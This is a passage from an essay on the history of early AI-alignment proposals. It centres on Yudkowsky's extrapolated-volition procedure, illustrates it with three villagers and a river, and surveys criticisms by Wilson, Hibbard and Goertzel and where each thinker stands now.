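2. It predicts what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".
3. It estimates how far to trust each prediction. A wish counts for less if it is unpredictable ("spread"), contradicts itself ("muddle") or would be hard to explain to the person as he is now ("distance").
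4. It looks for wishes that cohere, meaning that many people share them strongly and few strongly oppose them. This isn't a majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.
5. It acts on the wishes that cohere, and leaves people's options open where they don't. It needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it shuts down safely.

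Yudkowsky called this an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure meant mainly to find out what procedure people would prefer, which might be completely different. Two days after drafting the rules for conflicting wishes, he decided that they could make it too hard for humanity to improve on the programmers' first attempt. He left them in the paper but no longer thought they necessarily belonged in the starting procedure, so the published version didn't settle what should happen when wishes conflict.

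Eliezer Yudkowsky defended consulting everyone by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers were building the first superintelligence. Neither side would want the other to install its own beliefs. He thought the best advice each could give the other was to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, so he should follow that advice himself.

He also considered giving each person a separate future based on that person's wishes alone. He rejected this as a starting point because humanity could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but could not move back.

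### Three villagers and a river

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chidi live beside a river. Ana wants a dam to power her clinic. Ben, who fishes, wants nobody to touch the river. Chidi has an old quarrel with Ben and wants a dam that will flood Ben's field. Extrapolation changes their wishes as follows:

- **Knowing more:** they learn that a parasite in the river is making their children ill. All three want it removed, though none of them had asked for this.
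- **Thinking faster:** Ana realises that a small dam upstream would power the clinic without flooding anyone.
- **Being who they wish they were:** Chidi has always wished he were less vindictive, and he no longer wants to hurt Ben.
- **Growing up further together:** Ana and Chidi come to understand how Ben makes his living, and they oppose flooding his field. Ben still dislikes dams.

Let each of them score each proposal from −10 to 10. The machine will carry out anything that totals 20 or more and prevent anything that totals −10 or less. (Yudkowsky gave no numbers, so these are only an illustration.)

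| | Ana | Ben | Chidi | Total | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove the parasite** | 9 | 7 | 8 | 24 | Removes it |
| **Flood Ben's field** | −4 | −10 | −3 | −17 | Prevents it |
| **Build a small dam upstream** | 6 | −5 | 1 | 2 | Leaves it to the villagers |

Ben's field is safe only because Chidi wishes he were a better person. If Chidi would still hate Ben however long he reflected, and scored the flood at 9, the total would be −5 and the machine would not prevent the flood.

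Yudkowsky worried about the same thing on a larger scale. In his scenario, only 20 per cent of people are nice or would become so, and the rest might allow anyone with a computer to create innocent minds and torture them, or might exclude the 20 per cent from the next round. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to prevent it with a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. But even a good outcome might horrify the judge, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800.

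Another SL4 member, Michael Wilson, pointed out in October 2004 that extrapolation might destroy something a person values without anyone noticing. The person couldn't foresee the loss, and his extrapolated self might not report it. Wilson thought the AI running the process would have to watch for such losses, and programmers would have to look at possible futures during many trial runs.

Yudkowsky discouraged discussion of what sort of world the procedure would create. He announced that SL4 members could argue about it only if they had donated to the Singularity Institute. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of discussion, and $1,000 bought a pass until the Singularity. Anyone could still point out a problem without donating.

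Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that humanity's wishes would converge. If they didn't, the institute's machine would shut down safely, but he rightly argued that this wouldn't protect anyone from a different machine built by other people. He also thought the plan was close to his own, since any intelligent machine that valued human happiness would look ahead to what made people happy in the long run. He preferred a machine that kept interacting with people to one that computed a "final" answer in advance. That contrast is partly unfair, because Yudkowsky expected people to revise the procedure.

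### What each of them still took on trust

Goertzel, Hibbard and Yudkowsky all cited slavery as an example of how morals change. Goertzel observed that most people had once thought it ethical, and Hibbard saw its end as part of a long trend towards equality. Yudkowsky wondered which present-day customs would one day seem as horrifying, and he wanted his machine to find out by extrapolating humanity's moral growth. Hibbard hoped machines would speed up that growth, for instance by discovering that tolerant people are happier and then encouraging tolerance.

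The end of slavery shows that people's values can improve a great deal. But people judge old values by the ones they have now, so almost any lasting change will look like progress to those who live after it. Even if a machine correctly predicted how people's values would change, the new values might be worse.

Yudkowsky now relied on human agreement rather than on a moral truth that every mind would discover. He thought it "quite unlikely" that one moral theory held for everyone, though his machine would find such a theory if people would have found it themselves. He argued that hatreds cancel out, as when Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, while wishes like those of Gandhi, who loved everyone, add up. This is a reason to expect people to agree on preventing cruelty, but a missionary and an atheist can both love everyone and want opposite things for them. Yudkowsky believed that extrapolation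 would bring out the good in human nature, but added, "I'm not sure about this part."

Goertzel kept more of the older hope that the universe tends towards good values. He thought that, other things being equal, ethical principles were better if they fit the way the universe develops. He saw evolution as a movement towards joy, growth and choice, but it also produced parasites, which don't fit that pattern. He acknowledged that his three values resembled those of modern urban America, which makes it harder to believe that he had found them in the universe.

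Hibbard assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand happiness as people do. He seems to have been largely right about this, since today's chatbots can explain why being drugged into smiling is not a good life. But whether a machine acts on that understanding depends on what its training rewarded.

### Where they stand now

Goertzel remains an optimist. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (14 September 2026), he called the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "extremely incorrect". He was equally unimpressed by Anthropic head Dario Amodei's call for the leading laboratories to slow down. The essay's subtitle mentions "the math of emergent ethics", which suggests that he still expects good values to arise from the way complex systems develop.

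Hibbard's last long work on the subject appears to be *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). In a 2012 interview, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he used the phrase "1% machine" for an AI that serves the most powerful 1 per cent of humanity. He had warned SL4 about much the same danger in 2003.

Yudkowsky still recommended his proposal some years after publishing it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that responsible designers would not give an AI their own favourite ideas, such as libertarianism, socialism or "making people happy". But in 2004 he already thought that choosing a good goal was easier than getting a machine to pursue what its programmers meant. He now thinks nobody can get a machine to do that with present methods, so the question of whose wishes to extrapolate doesn't arise. In 2003 he told Hibbard that no government could force people to build a friendly AI.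 He now wants governments to stop people from building a superintelligence, which would require much the same inspections and control of computing power that Hibbard had proposed.
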